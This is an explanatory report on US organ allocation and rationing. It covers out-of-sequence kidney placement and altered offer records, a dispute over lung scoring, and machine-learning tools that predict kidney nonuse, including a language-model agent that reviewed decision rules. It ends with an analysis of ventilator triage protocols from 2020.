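Enforcement tightened before that work was finished. On August 11, the OPTN told its members that it was strengthening oversight, in a notice reproduced in The Alliance's *Staying Compliant with OPTN Allocation Policy* (2025). A public dashboard launched on August 27 showed that 15.2% of organ allocations in June had been out of sequence, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. HRSA also began sending the OPTN compliance reports on each of the 55 OPOs. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reports that the agency paused work on extending weighted scores, like the one for lungs, to other organs until the OPTN had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation.

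The table shows the share of transplanted kidneys that organ procurement organizations (OPOs) placed out of sequence. These are the most recent national rates, and they come from He and colleagues.

| KDPI | Nov 2023 to Oct 2024 | Nov 2024 to Oct 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| 21–34% | 13.5% | 9.5% |
| 35–85% | 24.8% | 20.4% |
| 86–100% | 29.6% | 30.7% |
| **All kidneys** | **20.2%** | **16.8%** |

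The practice declined for all but the lowest-quality kidneys, as one would hope if OPOs were dropping the cases hardest to defend. The OPTN changed the KDPI formula between the two years, so the categories contain slightly different kidneys. The rate by the end of the second year was probably below 16.8%, because that year includes several months before the directive, and He and colleagues describe the August action as a turning point.

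Fewer kidneys went unused in the second year, even though OPOs skipped fewer patients. The number of unused kidneys fell from 9,083 to 8,047, and the nonuse rate from 30.3% to 28.0%. OPOs placed 782 fewer kidneys out of sequence that year, and if all of those had been rescues, the number of unused kidneys should have risen. This is the best evidence so far that OPOs can skip fewer patients without losing kidneys, but it isn't conclusive. OPOs also recovered 1,191 fewer kidneys in the second year, and deceased donation fell in 2025 for the first time in 14 years, according to AOPO (2026), the OPOs' trade association. If OPOs were leaving the most doubtful kidneys unrecovered, nonuse would fall even if surgeons were no more willing to accept the rest.

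HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* lists median rates of out-of-order placement across OPOs of 18.5% for kidneys, 16.1% for livers, 10.7% for lungs and 4.9% for hearts from December 2024 to November 2025. These reports can't show whether skipping patients saved organs, because the dataset leaves out organs no hospital accepted.

### Altered offer records

The records behind all these figures are less reliable than they look. On December 2, 2025, HRSA (2025) wrote to the OPTN's president about a practice that Mid-America Transplant, an OPO, had described. Suppose Daniel's hospital accepts a kidney for him and then decides to give it to Ruth, its backup patient. The OPO typically changes Daniel's "yes" to a "no" in the computer system. The final record then shows that the hospital refused the kidney for Daniel and accepted it for Ruth, but not that it had first accepted it for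 Daniel.

HRSA also found raw data in which a "yes" or "no" had later become a bypass, or a "no" had become a "yes". The final match run data include only the latest response for each patient. This affects research on refusals as well as skipping, since some recorded refusals may have begun as acceptances. It also makes the recent decline harder to interpret, because regulators identify out-of-sequence placements by their bypass codes. An OPO under pressure could improve its figures by following the list more closely or by recording the same decisions differently. HRSA doesn't accuse anyone of the latter in its letter, and it thanked Mid-America Transplant for its openness.

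### The dispute over lungs

One way to reduce out-of-sequence placement is to bring the official order closer to what OPOs already do. The increase in the lung score's weight on distance can do this by moving nearby patients up the list, as it moved Peter ahead of the sicker Amina in the earlier example. The board made this change through an emergency procedure that requires public comment within six months, according to OPTN's (2026) summary of its February meeting.

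On February 24, 2026, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) objected to the change in a letter that 17 other patient groups supported. The foundation said the OPTN had advanced it in November 2025 despite unanimous opposition from its own lung committee. The committee had seen modelling in which the new weights increased deaths on the waiting list, particularly among the patients who are hardest to match. The change also cut the points for blood type and height, which exist to help those patients.

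The letter also described out-of-sequence placement of lungs as a problem that had "largely resolved itself". HRSA's median of 10.7% for the year to November 2025 doesn't support this. It is about the same as the 10% that Halpern and colleagues found after the new score began, though a yearly figure could hide a recent fall. The foundation's objection about deaths is stronger. A patient like Amina loses her place whether an OPO skips her or a new formula moves her down, and the new formula does it on every match run. The change might be justified if shorter journeys save enough lungs, but the lung committee, the body best placed to judge, had voted against it.

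### An official fast pathway for kidneys

In 2025, the OPTN's kidney committee drafted a rule for kidneys that need to be placed quickly. A kidney would qualify if the donor met at least two clinical criteria, such as more than five years of high blood pressure and death from loss of circulation, or if the kidney had been on ice for six hours. The committee decided to require two criteria after looking at kidney nonuse in 2023.

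| Donors in 2023 | Share of donors | Nonuse of their kidneys |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 27.9% |
| At least two criteria | 23.1% | 63.9% |
| At least three criteria | 8.3% | 78.8% |

Hospitals could decide which of their patients should receive fast-pathway offers. The computer would use each hospital's past decisions to screen out offers that hospital was unlikely to accept. The committee expected this to remove 59% of offers on a fast-pathway match run, compared with 27% for the existing filters alone, without disproportionately removing patients of any race, sex or age. The OPO would send the remaining offers in small rounds that several hospitals could review at once. If Daniel's hospital had opted in and usually accepted such kidneys, it would hear about this one, whether or not it was on the OPO's hot list.

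In a letter that July, HRSA (2025) raised several concerns. Like the OPTN's data committee, the agency thought that the criteria were too broad and that auditors couldn't reliably establish how long a kidney had been on ice when an OPO first offered it out of sequence. The kidney committee answered that the system logs the time of every electronic offer, but some members conceded that it doesn't capture phone calls. These records matter because an OPO could meet the six-hour criterion by making its offers slowly. A committee member defended the limit, saying that the chance of placing a kidney drops steeply at that point. Statistical models might identify kidneys at risk more precisely than a checklist. Guan, Studnia and colleagues (2026) explore this approach in *Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys*.

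The committee also disagreed about requiring electronic offers. The member whose program relied on open offers warned that a blanket requirement could leave more kidneys unused, because the coordinators who read electronic notices turn down kidneys that he accepts when an OPO phones him. He said that at some point use must matter more than equity. Dialysis Patient Citizens (2025), a patient group, is much stricter. It accepts departures from the list only in actual emergencies and opposes "anticipatory" ones, in which an OPO departs from the list because it expects refusals. The two-criteria test would allow anticipatory departures, but under a published rule instead of one coordinator's judgment.

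According to HRSA (2026), a separate workgroup on out-of-sequence placement took up the proposal and presented criteria for fast-pathway kidneys to the OPTN board in April 2026. It also presented a definition of an organ offer that requires electronic documentation. If the OPTN adopts both, OPOs will have a lawful way to place a difficult kidney quickly, and a phone call to a favored hospital will no longer count as an offer unless the OPO also records it electronically.

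## Models that predict when to leave the official order

An OPO coordinator who leaves the match run early does so because they expect the hospitals next in line to keep refusing the organ. The official fast pathway would replace the coordinator's judgment with a short checklist. Several research groups have instead trained models on past match runs to predict these refusals, and one group has worked out how certain a prediction should be before an OPO acts on it.

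### A forecast that changes as hospitals refuse

Guan and colleagues used the records of 25,785 donors whose kidneys OPOs offered in 2022 and 2023. Hospitals transplanted 72.5% of the 51,320 kidneys. The researchers trained their models on donors from the first 18 months and tested them on 6,090 donors from the last six. The best model, a random forest, averages the predictions of many decision trees to estimate the probability that hospitals will transplant none of a donor's recovered kidneys.

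The model gets more information as time passes. Before the first offer, it has the donor's age, creatinine and medical history, the risk index behind the KDPI, the OPO's name and the number of nearby hospitals. It forecasts again at clamp time, when surgeons cut off the blood supply to the donor's organs. Some hospitals have usually refused by then. Biopsy results arrive about three hours later.

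Guan and colleagues counted the hospitals that refused a kidney for a single patient separately from those that refused it for several patients at once. A refusal for one patient may mean only that the kidney doesn't suit that person, while a hospital that refuses it for several at once probably has doubts about the kidney itself.

The table shows how well the model ranked donors in the test period. AUC is the chance that the model gave the higher risk to the donor whose kidneys went unused when that donor was randomly paired with one who had at least one kidney transplanted. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

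| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Donor's history, before any offer | 0.87 |
| At clamp time, with refusals | 0.90 |
| Three hours later, with biopsy results but no refusals | 0.88 |
| Three hours later, with both | 0.91 |
| Six hours after clamp time, with both | 0.92 |

Refusals at clamp time were therefore more informative than a biopsy three hours later. This matters because it may be too late to start looking for a willing hospital by the time the biopsy results arrive.

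The model's accuracy, the share of donors it classified correctly, rose from 79% before any offer to 85% six hours after clamp time. That is 2 to 8 percentage points better than always predicting use, which would have been right 77% of the time because hospitals used at least one kidney from 77% of the test donors. Always predicting use would also have missed every unused kidney, and the researchers chose their cutoff partly to avoid that. The model is more useful for ranking kidneys by their risk of going unused than for predicting whether a particular one will.

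It also can't flag a kidney that went unused when the donor's other kidney was transplanted, because it counts a donor as a success if hospitals used either one. By the study's totals, there were at least 2,575 such kidneys, or 18% of all unused kidneys.

### Harder on average, but not always hard

Guan and colleagues then compared the donors whose kidneys OPOs had placed out of sequence with everyone else.

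| | Placed in order | At least one kidney placed out of sequence | No kidney used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average KDPI | 43% | 54% | 79% |
| Average donor age | 39 | 44 | 55 |
| Donor's heart had stopped | 32% | 43% | 45% |
| Biopsy showed marked scarring | 3.0% | 3.9% | 31.5% |
| Hospitals refusing for several patients by clamp time | 1.6 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| Predicted risk of nonuse at clamp time (test donors) | 22% | 40% | 72% |

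When OPOs skipped patients, the kidneys were harder to place on average than those placed in order, even among kidneys with similar KDPIs. But their donors still resembled the donors of kidneys placed in order more than the donors of unused kidneys. For example, marked scarring was hardly more common than in kidneys placed in order.

The result is compatible with the evidence from Yu and colleagues that half the donors involved had another kidney that the OPO placed in the normal way, though the two seem to conflict. Guan and colleagues' model scores donors rather than kidneys, so it gives both kidneys of a pair the same risk and can't explain why an OPO followed the list for one but not the other. Their out-of-sequence group also includes every donor with at least one kidney placed out of sequence, and their totals imply that 2,047 of these 3,216 donors had exactly one.

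Donors with both kidneys placed out of sequence generally had a higher predicted risk than donors with only one placed that way. In Yu and colleagues' data for 2024, the median KDPI was similarly higher when an OPO placed both kidneys out of sequence (64%) than when it placed only one that way (55%). Out-of-sequence placement seems to include both kidneys that would otherwise have gone unused and kidneys that could have been placed by following the list, and an average of 40% doesn't distinguish between them.

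The comparison is unfair to the OPOs in one respect, because the data don't record when a coordinator phones around for a willing hospital and fails. The failed attempts presumably involved worse kidneys than the successful ones, so OPOs may have been trying to place harder cases than the table shows. Guan and colleagues also say they can't determine from their model whether a particular kidney would have gone unused if the OPO had stayed with the list.

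### Putting a price on skipping patients

An OPO with a risk score still has to decide when to act. Pollack and colleagues address that question with a system they call the Arbitrator. It starts by estimating *p*, the probability that a hospital will accept the kidney for one of the first 100 patients on the match run. They chose 100 because hospitals had accepted about 90% of the kidneys they would eventually accept by that point. Of the kidneys still unplaced then, 58% went unused, compared with 20% of kidneys at the start of a match run.

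An OPO can go wrong by staying with the list when the first 100 patients' hospitals will all refuse, which puts the kidney at risk. Pollack and colleagues give this mistake a cost of 1. The OPO can also go wrong by leaving the list when one of those hospitals would have said yes, which wrongs the patients it skips. This mistake costs β, a number that the user chooses. The expected costs are:

Cost of staying = 1 − *p*

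Cost of leaving = β*p*

Staying is better when 1 − *p* is no greater than β*p*, or equivalently, when *p* is at least 1/(1 + β). Suppose *p* is 0.6 for the kidney for which Daniel is 40th on the match run.

| β | Cost of staying | Cost of leaving | Stay if *p* is at least | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.67 | Leave the list |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 | Stay |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.33 | Stay |

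The kidney and the forecast are the same in each row, but the recommendation changes when β passes 0.67. More data about kidneys wouldn't settle what β should be, because it is a value judgment about how bad it is to skip patients needlessly compared with leaving a difficult kidney on the list. Pollack and colleagues use 0.5 for their main results, so a needless skip counts half as much as a missed chance to rescue a kidney. Dialysis Patient Citizens, which accepts departures only in actual emergencies, would presumably want a much higher figure.

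The formula uses the same β no matter how many patients the OPO skips or who they are. It also assumes that every rescue works, because it assigns no loss to leaving the list when the kidney really was hard to place. If a rescue succeeds only with probability *r*, the expected loss from leaving becomes β*p* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*), and the OPO should stay whenever *p* is at least *r*/(*r* + β). With β at 0.5 and a rescue that works half the time, the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.5, and Daniel's kidney should stay on the list after all. Pollack and colleagues have no estimate of *r* because they excluded out-of-sequence placements from their data.

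### When the Arbitrator acts and when it defers

The true value of *p* is unknown, so the Arbitrator works with a range. It uses two sets of rules that a person can read. One is a single decision tree, which sorts each kidney into a group through a series of yes-or-no questions. The other consists of 80 rules taken from a random forest. For each group of kidneys, the researchers calculated a 99% confidence interval for the share that hospitals accepted early, using kidneys they had held back from training. If the observed share is *q* among *n* kidneys, the interval is:

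(*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 2.576

A model recommends an action only if its whole interval lies on one side of the threshold, and otherwise abstains. One group from the tree consists of kidneys recovered after 2019 with a KDPI between 41.5% and 60.5%, moderately high creatinine, little scarring and no coronary angiogram. For the 86 held-back kidneys in this group, the interval runs from 37.7% to 64.5%, consistent with 44 of them having been accepted early. The choice of β determines both whether the tool gives advice and what it advises. With β at 0.5, the threshold is 66.7% and the tree recommends leaving the list. With β at 1, the threshold of 50% falls inside the interval and the tree abstains. With β at 2, the threshold is 33.3% and the tree recommends staying.

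When both models recommend the same action, the Arbitrator adopts it. When only one recommends an action, the Arbitrator follows that one. If both abstain or they disagree, the tool defers the case, which means it makes no recommendation and passes the case to a person or another model. Pollack and colleagues had no human reviewers, so they used XGBoost, a more accurate model whose reasoning is too complex to read, to decide the deferred cases.

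At a β of 0.5, the Arbitrator resolved 93.5% of the 21,574 test kidneys and deferred the other 6.5%. In the table, "hard" kidneys are those that no hospital accepted within the first 100 offers, and "easy" kidneys are the rest.

| How the case was decided | Kidneys | Accuracy | Hard kidneys left on the list | Easy kidneys taken off it | XGBoost's accuracy on the same kidneys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
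| Both models agreed | 17,121 | 84.9% | 22.6% | 11.3% | 85.3% |
| Only the tree gave advice | 1,689 | 56.5% | 32.3% | 51.8% | 65.8% |
| Only the forest rules gave advice | 1,371 | 60.6% | 40.7% | 38.7% | 65.3% |
| Deferred to XGBoost | 1,393 | – | 30.0% | 29.3% | 70.4% |
| **All kidneys** | **21,574** | **80.2%** | **25.2%** | **17.0%** | **81.5%** |

Agreement between the models is a good sign that a recommendation is reliable, but advice from only one model is not. When only the tree gave advice, the Arbitrator took more than half of the easy kidneys off the list. It should have deferred these cases, because XGBoost was more accurate on them and they were harder, even for XGBoost, than the cases the Arbitrator did defer.

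Pollack and colleagues also tested a stricter version that acts only when both models agree. It resolved 79.4% of kidneys instead of 93.5%, but its average cost was lower (0.135 compared with 0.143), and it flagged slightly more of the unused kidneys that looked usable. The less strict version therefore resolves more cases but makes worse decisions, at least with XGBoost as the reviewer. Nobody has tested how well a tired coordinator would decide the same cases in the middle of the night.

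Based on the error rates, the tool, including XGBoost's decisions, would have departed from the official order for about 7,970 of the test kidneys, or 37%. Hospitals had accepted roughly 2,400 of those within the first 100 offers. For comparison, OPOs placed 22.6% of transplanted kidneys out of sequence in 2024, the year before the federal crackdown. The two percentages have different denominators, but the tool would clearly not be cautious with β at 0.5.

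### A language model checks the rules

Readable models are attractive mainly because a doctor can check 113 rules much more easily than 21,574 kidneys. Pollack and colleagues tried such a check with an agent based on OpenAI's language model GPT-6 instead of a doctor. They asked it to find relevant medical research and decide whether to keep each rule's recommendation, refer it to physicians or consider the opposite. The agent chose the 20 sources and devised its own criteria for judging the rules.

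The agent kept 62 rules, referred 43 for human review and proposed reversing eight. If OPOs followed its advice, 17,471 test kidneys, or 81%, would still be eligible for an automatic decision. Of the kidneys for which only one model had given advice, 32% would go to human review, compared with 10% of those on which the models agreed. This is consistent with the error rates above, which the agent's criteria did not use.

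All eight reversals would keep kidneys on the list when the rules would take them off. Six concern donors with high creatinine, which can be a sign of a temporary kidney injury, and these include the group in the worked example. Another of the six rules covers kidneys with a KDPI of 43.5% or less and very high creatinine, from donors who did not die from lack of oxygen. The interval for early acceptance for this group was 16% to 53%. The agent proposed offering these kidneys in the normal order, citing studies in which injured kidneys that surgeons had chosen to transplant lasted about as well as others.

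The studies are a good reason to transplant such kidneys, but they don't show that the hospitals at the top of the list will accept them. If surgeons refuse sound kidneys out of habit, an OPO should quickly send those kidneys to a hospital that will use them. Reversing the rule would help only if surgeons also changed their minds, as Pollack and colleagues acknowledge about one of the eight. The other two reversals concern scarring, and the researchers note that studies limited to kidneys with a KDPI above 85% can't settle the question for better ones. They describe all of this work as exploratory, and clinicians have not yet checked what the agent did.

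### Why a flagged kidney is not a transplanted one

The Arbitrator flagged 1,920 (70.1%) of the 2,738 unused test kidneys with a KDPI below 85%. Pollack and colleagues project that it could flag 43.9% of all unused kidneys, or about 3,700 of the 8,418 that went unused in 2023. They write that OPOs could have targeted and "potentially saved" these kidneys.

The number of extra transplants depends on how many of the 3,700 flagged kidneys hospitals would accept. If they accepted a quarter, about 925 more transplants would follow. Some of the kidneys had tumors, damage or scarring that would have led any surgeon to decline them, and others may already have been through a rescue attempt that the data don't record. But Guan and colleagues cite research suggesting that French surgeons would have used many of the kidneys that American hospitals turn down, so at least some extra transplants are likely.

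The flags would also do harm that the 70.1% doesn't include. XGBoost, which was slightly better than the Arbitrator at this task, recommended leaving the list for 5,170 test kidneys with a KDPI below 85%. Hospitals had accepted 1,870 of them, or 36%, within the first 100 offers. For each of these, an OPO following the advice would have skipped patients unnecessarily.

### A rescue rule that halved nonuse in simulation

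Sanjay Mehrotra, Masoud Barah and Vikram Kilambi simulated what would happen after a kidney was flagged. They modelled how hospitals had responded to past offers and used those models in a simulation of the national allocation system. Their rule, SAVE (Sliding Scale AdaptiVe Expedited), appeared in the *American Journal of Transplantation* in March 2026. When a kidney has a high risk of nonuse, SAVE sends offers for several patients at once. It also adjusts as results such as the current rate of nonuse come in, whereas a fixed cutoff would stay the same until a committee changed it. SAVE could cut nonuse by half, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Adaptive Algorithm Aims to Reduce Kidney Discards and Improve Transplant Access* (2026).

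Northwestern Engineering puts the potential gain at more than 3,000 lives a year. Halving the number of unused kidneys, which was 8,047 in the year to October 2025, would allow about 4,000 more transplants, but many of the recipients would have survived on dialysis anyway, at least for a time. The announcement is also too pessimistic in saying that a kidney is often no longer viable after a second patient refuses it. *Predicting offer burden to optimize batch sizes in simultaneously expiring kidney offers* reports that a quarter of transplanted kidneys had first been offered to at least 73 patients.

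*Evaluation of Opening Offers Early for Deceased Donor Kidneys* (2024), an earlier simulation of kidneys with a high risk index, shows how much such results depend on the details of the rule. Opening offers to the whole country after ten hours cut nonuse to 11%, and doing so after five hours cut it to 6%. Another version that also began after five hours left 30% unused, which was still a 45% reduction. The 6% figure is hard to believe for kidneys of this quality, because nearly a third of the donors with no used kidneys in Guan and colleagues' data had marked scarring, which earlier offers would not change.

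Both simulations are weakest in how they treat surgeons' behavior. A hospital that used to accept one risky kidney in ten may become more selective if it suddenly gets many more urgent offers. Mehrotra expects some resistance, both to the kidneys and to the pressure of deciding on offers made in batches. But hospitals might accept more kidneys if the organs arrived after fewer hours on ice.

A kidney can be offered to several patients at once without skipping anyone. Suppose Daniel's and Ruth's hospitals receive the offer together and have the same hour to reply. If both accept, Daniel gets the kidney because he ranks higher. *Accelerating Kidney Allocation* (Kosztowski, Mankowski and colleagues, 2019) found that a similar design could speed up placement and reduce nonuse for kidneys of any KDPI. A model's forecast could then set the number of hospitals in each round, and a wrong forecast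 would waste surgeons' time but wouldn't deprive Daniel of a kidney. That waste matters because some hospitals already receive up to 700 offers a month. Still, this use of prediction avoids most of the argument over β. It may face legal obstacles, though. The health secretary's 2025 directive called for a ban on batched offers, and Mehrotra's team thinks its own rule may need a waiver or a new reading of the requirement to offer kidneys in sequence.

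### Learning from past refusals

All these models are trained to predict surgeons' decisions. This is reasonable for forecasting refusals, but a refusal doesn't measure the kidney's quality. King and colleagues found that hospitals often refused a kidney for their top patient and then accepted it for another. The predictions of a model trained on such decisions can reflect the caution of particular hospitals, or an outdated belief about high creatinine, rather than a property of the organ.

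The offer data contain the altered responses that HRSA found, and they also don't show which of a donor's two kidneys a hospital accepted. If a donor had one early acceptance and both kidneys were eventually transplanted, Pollack and colleagues labelled both as easy, even though the second might have taken hundreds of offers. Nearly 23% of their donors had exactly one early acceptance.

A more serious bias may come from the kidneys that Pollack and colleagues left out. To study the official order on its own, they removed every donor with a recorded out-of-sequence placement, or about 16,000 kidneys. If the records show out-of-sequence attempts only when they succeed, as Guan and colleagues report, the study dropped the kidneys that were placed this way and kept the ones that nobody could place. It also dropped the donors' other kidneys, many of which hospitals had accepted early. Recent kidneys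 would then look harder to place than they were, and the Arbitrator would leave the list too early. The share accepted within 100 offers fell from 71.8% in 2016–2019 to 57.8% in 2023–2025, and the exclusion could explain part of that drop.

The fall also raises the question of how long a model stays accurate. Pollack and colleagues split their donors at random, so the test kidneys came from the same years as the training kidneys. Guan and colleagues tested their model on a period only six months later, which is still closer to how an OPO would use it. One of the Arbitrator's rules applies only to kidneys recovered by the end of 2019, so it cannot apply to new ones.

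Using the tool would make the data for training later versions less reliable. Once an OPO allocates every flagged kidney out of order, nobody finds out whether the patients at the top of the list would have received those kidneys. A kidney flagged by mistake and then transplanted would look in the data like one saved from discard, and the next version of the model would be trained on that error.

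### Who would get the kidney

The Arbitrator advises whether a kidney should leave the list, but not where it should go. Pollack and colleagues leave this to future work. Until someone solves it, an OPO that follows the tool's advice would still have to choose a hospital, probably from the same informal list of willing ones. Better advice on when to leave the list wouldn't by itself make the choice of recipients fairer.

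One approach is to predict which patient's hospital will accept a kidney. Martinez, Nasir and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Models for Kidney Offer Acceptance*, tried this at UNOS and Microsoft with 14.2 million offers. Their simplest model had an AUC of 0.83, but there were about 105 unsuccessful offers for every acceptance, so on average about 18 of those 105 would score higher than the accepted offer.

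The researchers preferred to judge the models by average precision, which summarizes how often a predicted acceptance is real. Their best model scored 0.094, compared with about 0.01 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. With a high cutoff, 21% of the acceptances the main model predicted were real. They roughly estimate that this could mean about five offers per placement, which would help with a kidney that now needs hundreds. But at that cutoff the model missed nine-tenths of all acceptances, and the median accepted kidney is already placed at position 18 on the list.

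The model also predicted acceptances less well for some groups of patients. Among more than 9,000 offers for children, it didn't correctly predict a single acceptance. Its predictions that a hospital would accept an offer were right 26% of the time for Black patients and 40% of the time for white patients, although hospitals accepted about 1% of offers for each group. An OPO that reordered the list by these predictions could move down children whom the official rules deliberately put near the top. Martinez and colleagues concluded that the models weren't ready for clinical use. They suggested predicting whether a kidney will be accepted early or late, as the Arbitrator does, but that leaves open the question of who should receive it.

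### Tools in use, and the missing trial

Some software already in use learns from past decisions but works within the official order. The OPTN made offer filters available to all kidney programs in 2022 and a predictive analytics tool in 2023. Default filters use a hospital's record of acceptances to screen out offers it would probably refuse. If a filter wrongly removes a kidney that Daniel's surgeon would have wanted, Daniel loses a chance at it. His hospital can change the filter's settings, though it has no control over an OPO's decision to skip him.

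None of the models that advise an OPO when to leave the list appears to be in live use. Guan and colleagues and Pollack and colleagues tested theirs only on past records. Organ Donation Alliance's *Advanced AI algorithms-driven agent based simulation for policy improvement* lists a tool that estimates a kidney's chance of use and identifies the hospitals most likely to accept it. Mid-America Transplant helped develop the tool, but the listing describes it as a research instrument. The official protocol in UNOS's *Accelerated placement of hard-to-place kidneys*, which UNOS lists as pending, uses a fixed cutoff, a KDPI of 75% or more, instead of a learned model. Guan and colleagues note that an earlier attempt to speed up offers by KDPI didn't increase kidney use, which is a reason to doubt the cutoff.

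Mehrotra's team hopes to pilot SAVE with the OPTN, starting with high-risk kidneys, and then measure transplants, kidney survival and effects on equity. A before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret because the KDPI formula, federal enforcement and the number of donors have all changed recently. Randomly assigning kidneys near the threshold to either the list or the rescue pathway would be more informative. The trial would also need to record every failed phone call and follow the patients whom the OPO skipped. Researchers could then estimate *r*, the success rate that the Arbitrator's formula leaves out, and count how many patients like Daniel lose a kidney for each kidney the pathway saves.

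## Ventilator triage protocols: how they rank patients, how well, and whether they were used

A hospital that runs short of ventilators may have only hours to rank its patients, and it has no national match run to follow. Crisis standards of care are official rules for rationing treatment when hospitals can't treat everyone. In 2020, 26 US states had such rules for ventilators. Fifteen of those states' rules ranked patients by SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), a score from 0 to 24 for how badly six organ systems are failing.

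### From organ failure to priority groups

European intensive care specialists drew up SOFA in 1994 to measure organ failure, according to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* (2026). It gives 0 to 4 points each for the lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, brain and blood clotting. Kidney points depend mainly on creatinine, with two points for a level of 2.0 mg/dL and four for a level above 5.0. The score uses routine tests and examinations, so a hospital's computer can calculate most of it. The specialists didn't design it for rationing. Unlike MELD, which puts the sickest liver patients first, ventilator protocols favor patients with low SOFA scores, because the protocols aim to save the most lives and a low score suggests a better chance of survival.

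New York's 2015 guidelines have three steps. Hospitals first exclude patients who would die almost immediately even with full treatment, such as those with certain cardiac arrests or severe burns. They then sort the rest into color groups by SOFA score. Patients who get a ventilator keep it for a fixed trial period, after which the hospital scores them again and may take it away. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fills a few gaps in the guidelines and sets out the cutoffs as follows.

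| Days on the ventilator | Red (first) | Yellow (second) | Blue (only if ventilators are left over) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 or less | 8 to 11 | 12 or more |
| 2 | Improved, and 11 or less | Unchanged at 7 or less | Worse, unchanged at 8 to 11, or above 11 |
| 5 | 7 or less, improved by at least 3 | 7 or less, improved by less than 3 | Worse, unchanged, or above 7 |
| 7, then every 2 days | – | 7 or less and improved | Everyone else |

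A lottery decides between adults in the same group. The guidelines reject first come, first served as a tiebreaker because it penalizes people with poor access to care, as Han and Koch (2020) explain in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*.

In April 2020 Massachusetts adopted a different kind of rule, which adds points for other illnesses. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that Boston-area hospitals used. A patient gets one point for a SOFA score below 6, two for 6 to 9, three for 10 to 12 and four for anything higher. The hospital adds two points if the patient's underlying conditions will probably cause death within five years, or four if within one year. Totals of 1 or 2 put a patient in the highest priority group, 3 to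 5 in the middle group and 6 to 8 in the lowest.

In a hypothetical example, three patients need a ventilator on the same morning. Helen has severe heart failure, and her doctor doesn't expect her to live another year. Marcus and Tariq were healthy until this illness.

| | Helen, 78 | Marcus, 45 | Tariq, 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA score | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| New York group | Red | Yellow | Blue |
| **New York order** | **1st** | **2nd** | **3rd** |
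| Massachusetts points for SOFA | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Massachusetts points for other illness | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Massachusetts total | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| **Massachusetts order** | **3rd** | **1st** | **2nd** |

Helen's rank under the Massachusetts rule depends on one doctor's estimate of how long she is likely to live. If the doctor thought she would probably survive more than five years, her total would be 1 and she would rank ahead of both men. The rule is written and published, but it leaves the doctor some discretion over one of its inputs.

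In New York, Marcus could get a ventilator and then lose it. If his score is still 9 after two days, he moves to the blue group. If it falls to 8 by then and to 7 on day five, he remains eligible, but if it is still 7 on day seven, he moves to the blue group. He would do so even though he has improved since he arrived and a score of 7 would have put him in the red group on his first day.

### Who would have lost a ventilator

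Doctors at three New York City hospitals tested an adapted version of the state's protocol on the records of 205 patients, chosen at random from the 1,002 adults intubated there between March 25 and April 29, 2020. The protocol would have put 117 of them in the blue group at some point, where they could have lost or been denied a ventilator. All 205 had in fact received one, and 28 of the 117 (24%) survived, compared with 42% of the patients who were never in that group.

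The score therefore had some predictive value, but acting on it would have meant many refusals or withdrawals for each additional life saved. If all 117 ventilators had gone to other patients with a 41% chance of survival, about 48 people would have lived instead of 28. This gain of 20 lives assumes that 117 suitable patients were waiting. Most of the patients who were blue after two days had scores below 11 and were in that group because they hadn't improved enough.

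A simulation with a realistic shortage suggests that the protocol could have increased deaths. In *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline During the Spring 2020*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used the records of a hospital system that had 263 ventilators before the pandemic. They simulated rationing once 250 were in use, which gave a 15-day crisis involving 674 patients. On average, about 164 patients lost or were refused a ventilator in the simulation. In reality, 44.4% of them (about 73) had survived, compared with 34.8% (about 53) of the newly intubated patients who received the reallocated ventilators. The difference in survival rates narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06), so the result is weak evidence of harm, but there is no sign of the intended benefit.

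The timing of the reassessments probably explains much of this. Nearly half of the patients whom the simulation selected for rationing had been on a ventilator for at least a week and had moderate scores, or low ones that had stopped improving. About 61% of them survived. A patient who is alive after a week has already survived several dangerous days that a new patient with the same score still faces. The New York planners were planning for influenza, but half of these patients needed a ventilator for 12 days or more.

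Walsh and colleagues then divided the blue group by current SOFA score, so that the sickest lost their ventilators first. The share of would-be survivors among patients selected for rationing fell to 25.3%. Their number fell from 73 to about 47, even though the revised rule selected 24 more patients. They devised and tested the revision on the same patients, so it may do less well elsewhere.

Missing and unreliable scores also affected the ranking. Protocols usually count a missing test as normal, which makes a patient who has not been fully tested look healthy. In the New York simulation, 31% of the patients who started in the red group lacked at least three of the six organ scores. Only 20% of the patients with these missing scores survived, about the same as in the blue group. Doctors also can't measure the brain component properly in a sedated patient, and most patients on ventilators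 are sedated.

### Good at the extremes, weak in the middle

The Massachusetts-type score ranked patients moderately well. Riviello and colleagues applied it to 498 intensive care patients at six hospitals in April and May 2020. Its AUC, the measure of ranking accuracy used for the kidney models, was 0.79 for deaths in the hospital. The researchers then simulated shortages among the 244 patients on ventilators to compare the score with a lottery.

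| Patients without a ventilator | Extra deaths using the score | Extra deaths using a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 244 | 8 | 23 |
| 140 of 244 | 76 | 88 |

In the mild shortage, the score identified a small group of patients, most of whom would have died anyway, and using it prevented 15 of the lottery's 23 extra deaths. In the severe shortage, using the score meant choosing among patients with middling chances of survival, and it prevented 12 of the lottery's 88 extra deaths.

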